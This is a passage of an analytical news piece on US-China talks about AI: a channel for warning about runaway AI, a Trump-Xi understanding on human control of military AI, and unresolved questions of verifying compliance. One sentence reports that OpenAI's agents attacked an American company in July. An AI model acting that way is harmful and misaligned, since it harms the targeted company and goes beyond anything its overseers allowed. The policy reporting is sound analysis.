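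The channel could become a useful signal if the governments used it. Warning the other government about one's own runaway AI is embarrassing and may reveal a weakness, so a government that did so early would be giving something up for the other's safety. But either could keep quiet and claim that an incident had not been serious enough to report. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company in July, and it is far from clear that Washington would have thought Beijing needed to know about such an event.

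Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to keep humans in control of military AI, but the agreement appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. It adds that Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, so the new understanding covers more operations, in vaguer terms. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but, when asked what those would be, said they had not gone into definitions, Realitatea's *Trump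 a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports.

In the interview where he announced the agreement, Bessent argued that American labs still had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The dialogue so far addresses accidents and misunderstandings. It does not limit the American lead or give either side a way to inspect the other's projects, so it gives China little new evidence about what the United States would do if it won.

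United Daily News reported that the next round was due on November 27. The official statements described here all came before that date, so they cover what the governments planned to discuss, not what they agreed. Three days before the meeting, Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common rules on that would improve on an exchange of good practices, because each government could then ask the other for evidence that its companies had followed them.
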